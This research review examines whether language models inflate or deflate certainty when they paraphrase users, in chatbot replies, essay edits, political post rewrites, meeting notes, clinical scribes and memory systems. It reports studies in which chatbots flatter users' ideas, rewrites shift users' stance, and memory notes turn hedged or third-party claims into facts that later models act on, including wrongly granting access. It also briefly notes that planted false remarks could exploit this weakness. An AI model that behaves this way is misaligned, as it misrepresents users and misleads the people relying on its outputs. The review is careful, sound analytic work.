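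*When Good Design Becomes the Problem* (Kim, 2026) describes the 36.3% as replies that return the user's language in a "more polished and semantically confident form". The coding instructions for reflective summaries don't mention confidence, so this description overstates the finding.

Moore and colleagues also describe a separate pattern, in which chatbots rephrased something the user had said and then extrapolated from it. One user recalled discussing whether an AI's inability to feel stillness "could be a bar to sentience". The chatbot proposed exploring the idea further because it was "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy". The chatbot made a tentative idea sound important but didn't say it was true, so this is closer to flattery than to certainty inflation. The researchers don't report how often chatbots rephrased and then extrapolated, but they do report that 37.5%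 of chatbot messages ascribed grand significance to the user or the ideas in the chat.

These figures aren't representative of ordinary use. All the participants reported harm, and the researchers left out logs that showed no signs of delusion. Nearly half of the messages came from two participants. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o, which is now well out of date.

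The Gemini model may also have counted too many summaries. In a random sample of ten messages for each of the 28 behaviours, Gemini reported the behaviour in question 49 times, while a majority of the human raters reported it 25 times. Those totals cover all the behaviours, and agreement varied considerably from one to another, so the error for reflective summaries alone could be larger or smaller.

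### Paraphrase in empathic replies

Models also paraphrase people frequently in well-liked replies. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), six models replied to Reddit posts from people seeking support. Between 95% and 100% of each model's replies restated something the person had said.

People also paraphrase often. Hired writers with a background in psychology paraphrased in 91% of their replies to the same kind of post, though Reddit users did so less often. The study records whether a reply contains a paraphrase, so one that turned "I think he's avoiding me" into "he's avoiding you" would count the same as an accurate one.

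The models differed more from people in how rarely they asked questions. In the first of the paper's two studies, only about 1% to 11% of replies, depending on the model, contained a question meant to better understand the person's feelings or situation. The usual reply began with paraphrase and reassurance, then moved to advice or information. If the paraphrase was too strong, the advice would be based on it before the person could object. But these were single replies to posts, limited to 150 words, and a model may ask more questions in a real conversation.

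Counselling offers a usable standard for replies that restate what a user said. Under the coding rules Zhu and colleagues use, a simple reflection adds "little or no meaning (or emphasis)" to what the client said. A chatbot that answers "I might cut down" with "You're going to cut down" would fail that standard because it adds certainty, even though it introduces no new topic.

Some developers ask for more than a simple reflection. In a training example from *Generation, Distillation and Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing-Style Reflections* (2024), a client says that the worst thing about smoking is having to hide it from family. The simple reflection rephrases this. The complex reflection is "You're feeling guilty and secretive about your smoking habit."

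The client hadn't mentioned guilt. The model was prompted to make a plausible guess about the client's emotions, values or reasoning, but not to always start with "it seems like" or "it sounds like". Those openings show the client that the counsellor is guessing. Without one, the guess reads as a report of what the client feels, so a developer who bans them for variety may unintentionally cause certainty inflation.

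### Edits to users' essays

People usually put their name to writing they have asked someone to edit, so an edit that changes how certain the writing sounds also changes what they appear to believe. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) examined this with essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a first draft after expert feedback. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to three models, with instructions that ranged from making a general revision to correcting only the grammar.

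The models changed the essays' meaning more than the students' own revisions did, even when told to correct only the grammar. The researchers measured this by how far each draft's embedding moved. The students' revisions moved the embeddings slightly and in various directions, whereas the models' revisions moved them a long way in much the same direction.

This is weaker evidence about certainty than it may seem. The models saw the expert's feedback along with the grammar-only instruction, and they may have acted on the parts about content. Embeddings also barely change when a text's certainty changes, as Belem and colleagues found, so a large move doesn't show that a text became more certain.

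The individual examples are more informative. One student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". In its grammar edit, Claude Haiku deleted "perhaps", which makes the claim more certain. It also added that America isn't ready "until we can implement them efficiently", which makes the student's opposition more conditional. Finally, it reversed the student's reason by changing the claim that the advantages didn't outweigh the disadvantages to a claim that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits. A certainty score would detect the deleted "perhaps" but miss the reversal, which is the worst of the three changes.

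Another student wrote that both sides had valid points but that the benefits came "to the forefront". GPT-5 mini, asked for a general revision, wrote that "a careful assessment shows" that the benefits outweigh the risks, appealing to an assessment the student hadn't mentioned. Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded a third student's enthusiastic introduction by adding that the cars have "a complex dual potential", which is more neutral than anything in the student's paragraph. Abdulhai and colleagues chose these passages to illustrate large changes, so the passages can't show how often edits inflate or deflate certainty.

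The paper's best-known figure comes from a separate experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, with 55 of them randomly given access to GPT-4o mini. According to the abstract, extensive use of the model led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral. The introduction instead describes a 70% change in stance from for or against to neutral. These claims differ because if 20% of essays were neutral without the model, a 70% increase would raise the share only to 34%.

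The word "led" also deserves some caution because the researchers randomised access to the model, but the 27 extensive users chose to use it that much. Someone with no strong opinion about money and happiness may be more willing to let a model write the essay.

The result concerns the position an essay takes, and taking a neutral position isn't certainty deflation. A neutral essay can also be written with great certainty, as in "money clearly brings happiness to some people and not to others". These participants often had the model generate the text, so there may have been no earlier draft to weaken.

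### Rewritten political posts

With social media posts, researchers can compare the rewrite with the original. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models improve people's posts or draft posts from one-sentence arguments. The texts covered 13 contested topics. They told the models to preserve the writer's voice and meaning, then used classifiers to score each text's stance from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

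If x is the original's score and y is the rewrite's, the change is

β = y − x

and an average β above zero means that the model moved posts towards support. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, did this on every topic in the main analysis of improved posts except atheism, where it moved them towards opposition. Most of the other models showed similar patterns, though for a few combinations of model and topic the shift was too small to distinguish from zero.

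Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) summarize their research in *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, writing that models "consistently changed the direction of social media posts". The paper's main analysis found that rewrites moved along the scale in a consistent direction. The quote could be read as saying that posts switched sides, but this analysis excluded rewrites that did, on the grounds that a user would be unlikely to publish them. Including them gave similar results.

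Whether such a shift strengthens or weakens a post depends on what the user believes. Tsirtsis and colleagues also built a mathematical model of how these edits could spread through a network, and its simplest version shows why. It treats the edit as

y = m·x + (1 − m)·ν

where ν is the opinion towards which the AI pulls every post, and m, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the user's own opinion. The table uses made-up values, m = 0.8 and ν = 0.7.

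| Original post | x | y | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 0.90 | 0.86 | Weaker support |
| Mild support | 0.60 | 0.62 | Stronger support |
| Strong opposition | 0.10 | 0.22 | Weaker opposition |

The same pull makes one user sound keener and two others less keen. The formula simplifies, and the researchers also ran simulations with curves fitted to their data. But the formula shows that an average shift towards support isn't evidence of a general tendency to overstate.

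The scores also measure stance, not certainty. A writer can take an extreme position tentatively, as in "I'm not sure, but perhaps we should ban all guns," or a moderate one firmly, as in "we definitely need slightly stricter background checks." The paper opens with a post that says AI "might be a useful tool" in education and an edited version that urges everyone to embrace it. That edit would clearly inflate certainty, but the researchers invented the example as an illustration. Their data are best described as showing a change in how far a post leans to one side.

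### Meetings, interviews and public comments

Notes of a meeting can turn a suggestion into a decision. If someone says "maybe we should move the launch to May" and the notes say that the team agreed to move it, people who missed the meeting may start changing their plans. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), which presents a method for finding failures in meeting assistants, calls this "overstated decision finality". Its categories also include:

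- "overconfident paraphrase", when the assistant turns a vague remark into a confident factual claim
- "fabricated action items", when it assigns a task or deadline that nobody accepted
- "speaker misattribution", when it credits a proposal or objection to the wrong person
- "unjustified quantification", when it gives a count or a complete list that the transcript doesn't support

Turning a suggestion into a commitment is also overstatement, but it is easy to overlook because the original sentence may express no doubt about any fact. If "Someone should check the budget" becomes "Priya will check the budget by Friday" in the notes, they record a commitment that Priya never made.

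These categories describe what can go wrong, but not how often. They also omit the opposite error, in which the notes record a firm decision as a mere suggestion. A team could lose as much time by missing a real decision as by acting on one that was never made.

Summaries of interviews and public comments can also misstate how many people held a view, which they usually have to report. Suppose 60 of 200 residents who comment on a new road object to the noise. The summary "most residents object to the noise" turns a minority into a majority, even if it reports each objection in the right words. The closest match to this error is "unjustified quantification" in meeting notes, which covers invented counts more generally.

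A summary's claim about how many residents objected is easier to check than whether "likely" is stronger than "probably", because someone can label each comment, count the objections and compare the total with the summary. The summary should also say "most of the residents who commented", because residents who comment may differ from those who don't.

Some uncertainty may disappear from an interview before a model summarizes it. *Preserving Pragmatic Integrity* proposes comparing original transcripts with cleaned-up ones, using more than 700 long interviews from the Brazilian television programme *Roda Viva*. Editors often remove filled pauses and restarts, such as "it was, um, well, I suppose it was the minister". The paper's hypothesis, which has no results yet, is that these hesitations signal caution and that removing them may encourage models to present uncertain statements as categorical.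 If so, a summary could match the cleaned-up transcript perfectly and still make the speaker sound too sure.

### Clinical notes from patients' speech

Many doctors now use an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. The scribe restates what the patient said and records the doctor's questions and conclusions. If it mixes them up, the note can attribute a claim to the wrong person.

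*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of these systems, lists overstated certainty among the errors that scribes can make when turning a transcript into a note. It also describes how wrong speaker labels can turn a doctor's question into a fact that the patient reported. "Do you get chest pain at night?" would then become "patient gets chest pain at night". In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, doctors describe correcting similar errors, including a draft that attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient. These reports show that the errors happen, but not how often.

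In the largest dataset, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared AI drafts with the final, clinician-edited versions of 62,811 note sections from the University of California's health system. Where clinicians had replaced text, 4,803 sections went from no hedges to at least one, and 3,135 went from at least one to none. By the study's scoring, 3,440 sections became less certain and 2,516 became more certain.

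The clinicians' extra hedges may come mostly from the extra text they wrote, so they don't necessarily show that the drafts were too confident. In the sections that contained a hedge before or after the edit, clinicians lengthened the text they replaced from an average of about 13 words to 20. A rough calculation from the published totals gives 5.5 hedges per 100 words before editing and 5.3 afterwards.

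The word list makes this more likely. The researchers classed 386 of its terms as adding uncertainty and only 46 as adding certainty, so almost any added sentence has a better chance of counting as a hedge than as a booster. Common replacements included "or" for "if", which often has nothing to do with doubt. The most frequent replacement does look like a real correction: clinicians changed "likely" to "possibly" 71 times.

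Even a real increase in hedging wouldn't show that the scribe had overstated the patient's certainty, because Zhou and colleagues compare the draft with the final note, not with what the patient said. A doctor may add "possible" because of a test result or for legal protection. If the patient had said "I've definitely got an infection", an accurate restatement would be more certain than the doctor's final assessment.

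Two further studies tested models on records written by clinicians, and their results conflict. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) had three models summarize 1,200 clinical texts for other clinicians and rewrite them for patients. The study tracked each medical finding and the words that showed how sure the writer was, such as "possible" in "possible pneumonia". With plain prompts, the models kept only 33% to 55% of the findings. Of those they kept, 38% to 45% lost the qualifying words and became definite statements, while about 1% to 2% became more hedged.

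The test's design partly explains that imbalance. Its scale has levels for findings that are absent, probable, possible, unresolved or only under investigation, but none for findings that are definitely present. A model that changed "pneumonia" to "possible pneumonia" would therefore deflate the claim without affecting the results. In addition, about a third of the pairs are negations such as "no pneumonia", where removing "no" would reverse the finding, which is a different error from making a doubtful finding sound more certain.

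The figures from Du and colleagues imply that Claude Haiku 4.5 makes 27 to 39 shifts towards certainty for every shift away from it, depending on the task. Belem and colleagues found a ratio of only 1.9 for the same model on single radiology sentences, using a judge that could detect changes in both directions. The tasks differed, but the lower ratio is probably a better guide to the model's overall tendency towards certainty.

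Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, found almost no inflation of hedged diagnoses. To each of 300 hospital admission records, they added a diagnosis that the record didn't support, worded as an unresolved possibility. Language models then summarized each patient's stay from the record. The main model, Gemma 4 26B, repeated the added diagnosis in 25% of cases where that diagnosis often occurs alongside the patient's main condition, and in 16% where it rarely does.

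The models nearly always kept the hedge. At most 0.6% of the summaries stated the added diagnosis as confirmed. For Gemma, therefore, fewer than 4% of the diagnoses that reappeared were stated as confirmed. A clinician checked 24 pairs of summaries and found 10 in which the diagnosis had carried over, and all 10 still presented it as possible.

Liu and colleagues used newer models than Du and colleagues did and tested one prominent type of hedge, a diagnosis that the note explicitly left open. Models may preserve that kind of hedge and still drop a passing "may" in a long document. The study also shows that keeping a hedge doesn't always prevent harm. The clinician judged that several of the unsupported diagnoses that carried over would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment, even when presented as possibilities.

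Neither study used patients' speech, so these data can't show whether a patient's hedge is easier to lose than a radiologist's. It could be, because "I think it started on Tuesday, or maybe Monday" is less conventional than "cannot exclude", and a scribe has to process it together with interruptions and transcription errors.

### A test that would settle the matter

A direct test could use sets of user messages that make the same claim with different degrees of certainty:

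| Version | User's message |
|---|---|
| Booster | The new drug is definitely causing my headaches. |
| Plain | The new drug is causing my headaches. |
| Strong probability | The new drug is probably causing my headaches. |
| Weak possibility | The new drug might be causing my headaches. |
| Opinion | I think the new drug is causing my headaches. |
| Source | My doctor said the new drug is causing my headaches. |

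Researchers would write a few hundred such sets about health, work, relationships and plans, and place each message in an otherwise identical conversation. Each model would then restate the message in forms that matter in practice, such as an ordinary reply, a requested summary, a grammar correction and a meeting note. Some messages should contain a "maybe" that is only polite, and a model shouldn't lose marks for recording those messages as plain proposals.

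Scoring could start with a judge comparing the model's restatements of two versions of a user's message, for example one that says "might be causing" and one that says "is causing", without seeing the originals. If the model has preserved the difference, the judge should usually pick the restatement of the firmer message as more certain. If the judge mostly sees no difference, the model has erased it.

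The second step would compare each restatement with its own original, in both orders, to find whether the model raised or lowered the certainty. A model that writes "is causing" for both messages has inflated the weaker one, and a model that writes "may be causing" for both has deflated the firmer one. The researchers could then report CD and the inflation-to-deflation ratio separately for each level of certainty, so that an average doesn't hide how a model treats "might". They should also report how often the restatement leaves out the claim, because a model could otherwise get a good score by omitting everything doubtful.

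This wouldn't need an enormous sample. Suppose a model restates 300 unrelated hedged messages, inflating the certainty of 60 and deflating that of 30. If inflation and deflation were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about twice in 1,000 tries. The judge's errors are a bigger worry than sample size, so the researchers should test it on restatements known to keep the original certainty and compare its ratings with those of human panels. Asking another group of people to restate the same messages would provide the human rate that is missing for ordinary conversation.

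Invented messages would still be tidier than real ones, so the next step would be to score real conversations. Moore and colleagues already have a large set of chatbot messages labelled as reflective summaries, and the user messages that came before them. They would have to do the scoring themselves, because they don't plan to release the full logs, to protect the participants' anonymity. The scores would show how often those summaries overstated what the user had said, though only for an unusual group of people and mostly for an old model.

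## What happens to user statements that an assistant stores as memories?

Software that writes an assistant's memories often drops wording that limits a user's claim. The best evidence is for wording that shows who made the claim or how long it was meant to hold. There is less evidence that the software drops plain hedges such as "probably". The three main experiments examine notes that software wrote from mostly invented conversations, and they don't measure what an assistant says in a live reply.

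### From a message to a note

Suppose a user asks for breakfast recipes in March and mentions that her doctor said her new drug might be causing the headaches she gets when she skips breakfast. In June, she asks the assistant to help her prepare for a medical appointment. The model may then have only a one-line note from the March conversation.

*Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) describes the usual process. Software first splits the conversation into pieces, such as single turns, whole sessions or topics. A language model then follows a fixed prompt to write the key facts from each piece as separate entries. When the user later asks a question, the software finds the entries most similar to it and gives them to a model along with the question, and the model answers from that text.

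*AMemGym* (2026) includes a memory-writing prompt that casts the model as a "Personal Information Organizer" and instructs it to extract "distinct, manageable facts", such as preferences, names, relationships and important dates. A model that takes "facts" literally can either leave out a doubtful claim or record it as a fact.

Some systems also force each entry into a fixed form. In an example from *NeuSymMS* (2026), a user says he has just moved to Toronto, and the model produces a record with the subject "user", the relation "lives_in" and the value "Toronto". The record has no separate field for a hedge like "might" or a source like "my doctor said". The model does assign a confidence score, 0.95 in this case, but a low score could reflect either the user's uncertainty or the model's uncertainty about what he meant.

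### Real memories from ChatGPT

Users rarely ask for the memories that an assistant stores. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from the donated chat histories of ChatGPT users and found that only 4% followed a message with an explicit request, such as "remember" or "save". *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found about 5% among 7,051 memories from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Both studies identified requests by searching for particular words, so they may have missed some. Still, most of the memories seem to record things that users said in passing, without thinking about how they would read months later.

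Dash and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate how well the user's messages supported each memory. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some ratings were low because the user had uploaded a file that GPT-4o couldn't see. Others were low because the memory went beyond what the user had said, as when a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana". The user may well like Nirvana, but could have been making a playlist for someone else.

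These ratings don't measure certainty. GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the conversation, and it could have accepted a change from "might be" to "is" as a paraphrase.

Zaman and Hoque argue that ChatGPT's memory records passing symptoms as lasting traits, as in "User experiences a persistent dry cough". They support this with a few examples, in which a model had replaced identifying details, and do not report how often it happens.

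Both datasets come from an older version of ChatGPT's memory. In 2026 OpenAI announced a background process called "dreaming", which builds the memory from many conversations. If that process rewrites its own notes, small changes could accumulate, as they did when models repeatedly paraphrased radiology reports. There seems to be no published measurement of this.

### Casual remarks become flat facts

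In *Manufactured Confidence*, the independent researcher Alex Kwon tested mem0 and LangMem, two software packages that give assistants a memory. In the experiments, a fictional employee named Alice is cleared only to view files. In one message, a user complains about a broken coffee machine and adds that "Alice made admin last Friday". mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." Both packages wrote a similar note for each of five versions of the remark. A third system stored every message word for word.

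None of the five remarks contains a word such as "probably" or "I think", although Kwon describes them as hedged. They are casual, and one even begins with "Just confirming". The sentence "Alice made admin last Friday" fully commits the speaker to the claim. The notes lost the casual tone and any sign that a user had made the remarks, so this is mainly attribution loss.

The scoring also favours the word-for-word system. A note fails if it states the promotion without an attribution, and the label "user:" counts as an attribution. The word-for-word system puts that label in front of every message, so its notes could not fail.

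To test whether one language model was responsible, Kwon had four models write mem0's notes and counted how many of the five notes stated the promotion without any sign of doubt.

| Model writing the notes | No sign of doubt | No attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

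All four models mostly wrote unhedged notes, so the behaviour isn't specific to one model. But the test used only five remarks, and none contained a hedge, so it doesn't show how these models would treat a word like "probably".

A smaller experiment did include hedges in its claims about 12 fictional people. It used Zep, a memory service that stores facts as links between people and things.

| Wording of the claim | Stored as a flat fact |
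|---|---|
| The person is "probably" an admin | 0 of 12 |
| "Rumor has it" that the person was promoted | 11 of 12 |
| The claim is attributed to someone | 12 of 12 |

This is the closest test of what happens to a remark such as "I think the drug might be causing my headaches". Zep never turned the hedge into a flat fact, though it would get the same score if it had stored nothing about those people. Evidential markers such as "my doctor said" nearly always disappeared, which suggests that they are at greater risk than hedges such as "might". The test covered one product and 12 invented people, and Zep also keeps the original message alongside the stored fact.

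### A remark that used to be true

A note can also mislead because the facts have changed since it was written. Kwon wrote conversations in which someone mentions early on that Alice is an admin, followed by unrelated chat. By the time a later model has to decide what Alice may do, her access has gone back to view-only.

When the same conversation included the correction, both mem0 and LangMem updated their notes, and the later model granted none of 16 requests. When the correction wasn't in the conversation, both packages kept the promotion as a fact. The later model then granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0's note and 12 of 16 with LangMem's.

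This isn't certainty inflation in itself, because a word-for-word record would have been just as out of date. But the style of the note can make the problem worse. LangMem's note had Alice being promoted "last week", which isn't useful to a reader a few weeks later. The note from mem0 at least included an approximate date.

### How later models use the notes

Kwon then left out the memory software and gave notes about Alice directly to models that decided on access requests. Alice's true clearance was still viewer. The table shows how often each model granted her access she shouldn't have had.

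| Note given to the model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her clearance is admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| A user states that it is admin | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| The system of record says it is admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| She is probably an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| Rumor has it that she is an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
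| Recorded as admin but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 81% figure is effectively a ceiling, because the remaining requests needed a clearance higher than admin. Adding a hedge made a large difference for every model, while naming a user as the source made little difference except for Claude Haiku 4.5. When Kwon reversed the set-up and gave three models a flat note that understated Alice's clearance, they refused every legitimate request, so the models weren't simply inclined to say yes. In a second task about approving expenses, naming the source had no effect, and hedges helped less than they had with access requests.

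The distinction between expressing confidence and describing a source is less clear than these results suggest. "Rumor has it" and "reportedly" both describe a source, but while most models took the first as a reason for doubt, four of the five treated the second exactly like a plain statement. When GPT-4o mini and Llama granted access based on "reportedly", their explanations never mentioned the doubt. Sonnet mentioned it in 18 of 19 cases and granted access anyway. The newer GPT-5.4 did much better, wrongly granting only 5% of requests across three kinds of hearsay.

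These percentages come from small sets of invented cases run at temperature 0, so they don't estimate how often memory causes bad decisions in practice. Someone could also exploit the same weakness by deliberately planting a false remark.

### Who made the claim?

A larger experiment tested attribution loss with pairs of conversations. In one pair, a user asks an assistant to check an airline's cancellation policy. In the first conversation, the lookup result includes a third party's report that the user's home city is Asterhaven. In the second, the user gives the city in her request and the lookup result doesn't include it. The conversations are otherwise identical. Only the second supports the note "The user's home city is Asterhaven."

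*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthMem-Bench, a test made up of 350 such pairs built from 50 customer-service conversations. In one half of each pair, the user states the whole claim. In the other, the claim or a crucial part of it comes from another source, such as an outside document or the assistant, and the user never endorses it.

The researchers tested seven memory-writing prompts with each of seven language models, for 49 configurations. They adapted most of the prompts from products such as mem0, LangMem and Letta, but ran them in a common set-up rather than in the products themselves. An LLM judge then classified each unendorsed claim as missing from the notes, kept with its limits, or "upgraded", meaning that a note presented it as, for example, a plain fact about the user or the user's own decision.

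The writers upgraded claims in 48 of the 49 configurations. On average, they upgraded 17.8% of the unendorsed claims, kept 8.2% with their limits and left out 74.0%. They therefore upgraded about two thirds of the claims they stored.

Only one configuration, GPT-5.5 with a prompt based on an older version of mem0, had no upgrades, because it stored none of the 350 unendorsed claims. Storing few of these claims also makes some models look more careful than they are. The last column below is calculated from the published counts.

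| Model | Claims stored | Claims upgraded | Upgraded share of stored claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11.2% | 5.2% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 12.7% | 6.0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.6% | 16.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23.8% | 20.2% | 85% |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.8% | 20.7% | 56% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 34.4% | 25.5% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.4% | 30.4% | 77% |

GPT-5.5 upgraded about a sixth as large a share of all claims as Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Much of that gap is because GPT-5.5 stored far fewer claims, and it still upgraded nearly half of those it stored. Leaving out a third party's report may be sensible, but GPT-5.5 also stored only about half of the claims that came from the user.

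Zhan and colleagues tested how often the writers would upgrade claims that they otherwise left out, by marking the claim in the conversation and telling the writer to store it. With an otherwise minimal prompt, the share of unendorsed claims that the writers stored rose from 25% to 84%, and the share they upgraded rose from 22% to 56%.

How often the models upgraded claims also depended on the prompt. They upgraded 96% of the unendorsed claims they stored when the prompt prohibited adding information about where a memory came from. They upgraded 47% with the prompt adapted from LangMem, which called for caveats on reported or uncertain information. The average across all seven prompts therefore depends on which prompts the researchers chose.

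### A suggestion becomes a decision

One group of pairs tests whether a writer confuses the assistant's words with the user's. The assistant suggests a lasting choice, and the user neither accepts nor repeats it. For example, the assistant might say, "You could make email your default for receipts," and the user might move on to another question. The note "The user has decided to receive receipts by email" would be wrong because the user made no such decision.

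The writers stored such suggestions in 27.4% of cases, and in 47.4% of those (13.0% of all cases) they presented the suggestion as the user's own choice. This goes further than dropping a hedge, because the user hadn't expressed even a weak commitment. The user is also unlikely to notice, since the conversation itself contains no error.

Third parties' reports were upgraded more often, in 39.1% of cases. Outside suggestions about what the user might like became user preferences in only 3.3% of cases. An average over all the groups hides these differences.

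The judge's decisions seem reasonably reliable. Zhan and colleagues had a second model check 8,686 cases, chosen to include many difficult ones, and it agreed with the judge on 85% of them. A third model then cast the deciding vote on the disagreements, which changed fewer than 1% of all the judgments.

The researchers then tested how models use the notes by giving seven models a note and a request that left out a necessary detail, such as the user's home city. When the note omitted the source, the models acted on the claim in 50.3% of cases where the user hadn't endorsed it and 49.4% where the user had stated it. Similar rates were expected because both notes had the same text. It is more worrying that the models still acted on 40.5% of the unendorsed claims when the note named the source. This fits Kwon's finding that naming a source does little to restrain a later model.

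In a test of the whole process, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the notes and then acted on them. It took a prohibited action in 59 of 350 cases, all of them among the 139 in which it had stored the unendorsed claim. The benchmark prohibits these actions because it requires such details to come from the user, but some of the actions would be harmless in everyday use.

### How long was the claim meant to hold?

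A stored note can identify the speaker and keep every hedge but still make a claim cover a longer time. "I am working at Corvida" presents a job as ongoing and possibly temporary, whereas "I work at Corvida" presents it as settled. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues, 2026) uses its benchmark, LAPSE, to test whether memory writers preserve this difference.

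The study used matched pairs of messages that differed only in verb form. Both messages in a pair named the same invented employer, used the same verb, carried the same date and appeared in the same short conversation, so the topic can't explain any difference in how faithfully the notes kept the verb form. The pairs covered eight kinds of fact, including jobs, cars, lodgings and classes.

| Memory writer | Usable pairs | Only "am working" changed form | Only "work" changed form |
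|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 128 | 87 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 128 | 71 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 125 | 52 | 0 |
| Total | 381 | 210 | 0 |

In 210 of 381 pairs, the writer changed a statement like "I am working at" to "works at" but left the matching "I work at" unchanged. It never changed only the second statement.

The researchers analysed these counts with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs in which exactly one of the two notes changed form. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the "am working" note changed and *c* the number in which only the "work" note did. If verb form made no difference, each of these pairs would be like a coin toss, equally likely to count towards *b* or *c*. The *p*-value is the chance of getting at least *b* heads in *b* + *c* tosses. When *c* is zero, this is

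p = (1/2)^b

For GLM-5.2, *b* is 52, so the chance is about 1 in 4.5 quadrillion. That figure overstates the evidence, because pairs about the same kind of fact share a template, so they aren't independent. A more cautious test that treats each kind of fact as a single observation still gives *p*-values of 0.016 or less for all three writers.

Panthi and colleagues found the same result in the eight other models they tried. Across all 11 models, 722 pairs had a change in only the "am working" note, and no pair had a change in only the "work" note.

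The zero may partly reflect the style of memory notes, which are usually in the third-person simple present, as in "The user works at Corvida". Putting every statement into that style would change the first statement and keep the second, as Panthi and colleagues acknowledge. The result shows that the notes lose information, but not that the models believed the job was permanent. Style can't be the whole explanation, because the rate varied by topic. DeepSeek changed all 16 statements about lodgings, while GPT-5.6 Luna changed none.

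### Released software and real conversations

The effect also appeared when the researchers installed memory software and let it write its own notes. Using DeepSeek V4 Flash, mem0 changed 49 of 128 "am working" statements to the simple present. Graphiti, the open-source software behind Zep, changed 47 of the 95 it stored, and Letta changed 62 of 90.

Explicit time limits were often lost too. In two further sets of 128 statements, again with DeepSeek as the writer, mem0 dropped "at the moment" 104 times and "for now" 91 times. Most of those notes had only a date instead. A later reader can see from the date how old the information is, but not that the user expected the situation to change.

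These rates depend heavily on the model that writes the notes. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote them, mem0 changed only 15 of the 128 "am working" statements and dropped "at the moment" once. It also erred in the other direction, adding "currently" to 16 plain statements about a borrowed cello. The main count does not include these as reversals because the verb stayed in the simple present.

Panthi and colleagues then tested 104 statements about people's lives from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and from two curated benchmarks. The three writers changed between 17% and 33% of the statements in the present progressive that had no other time cue, compared with 42% to 68% in the main test. They lost the sense of an ongoing situation in about half of the statements such as "I have been taking this drug". The samples are small, and the researchers found them by searching for particular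 wording, so they don't show how common the problem is among users.

### Mixed effects on later readers

Models expected a fact to last longer when a note stated it in the simple present instead of the progressive. Panthi and colleagues took notes in which mem0 had kept the progressive, changed only the verb to the simple present, and asked three models how likely each fact was to still hold eight months later. Average estimates rose by 18 to 37 points on a 100-point scale.

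The effect on the models' actions was much less consistent. In another test, a model could either use the stored detail to complete a request or ask the user to confirm it first. The table shows how often each model used the detail without asking.

| Later model | Age of note | "Works at" | "Is working at" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 8 months | 64% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 month | 46% | 39% |
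| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 month | 53% | 49% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3 months | 58% | 66% |

The difference for DeepSeek could be chance, and Kimi's was in the opposite direction. The rows aren't directly comparable, because the researchers chose the age of the notes separately for each model so that it would sometimes ask and sometimes not. Among models not in the table, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 asked about every note that was at least a month old, and Gemma 4 31B never asked, so the verb made no difference to whether they checked.

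The test counts how often a model responded with a question, not how often it made an error. Panthi and colleagues also didn't test how people read the two verb forms, so it is unclear how much the notes would mislead a human reader.

### Which errors can the experiments detect?

Each experiment detects some errors in a stored note and misses others:

| Change in the note | *Manufactured Confidence* | Zhan and colleagues | Panthi and colleagues |
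|---|---|---|---|
| "Might be causing" becomes "is causing" | Only in the test of Zep | Not tested separately | No |
| "My doctor said" disappears | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Is taking" becomes "takes" | No | No | Yes |
| "Is causing" becomes "may be causing" | No | No | No |

None of them measures certainty deflation. If a user firmly stated her home city and the note read "the user may live in Asterhaven", the judge in AuthMem-Bench would have no category for the added doubt. If the claim had come from a third party, the same "may" could even count in the note's favour, because the judge accepts uncertainty as a way to keep the claim within its limits.

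LAPSE comes closest to a balanced test because it could have detected changes in both directions, but it tests scope over time rather than certainty. Someone who says "I am working at Corvida" is just as sure of where she works as someone who says "I work at Corvida", so the 210 changed notes are cases of scope widening and don't belong in counts of lost hedges.

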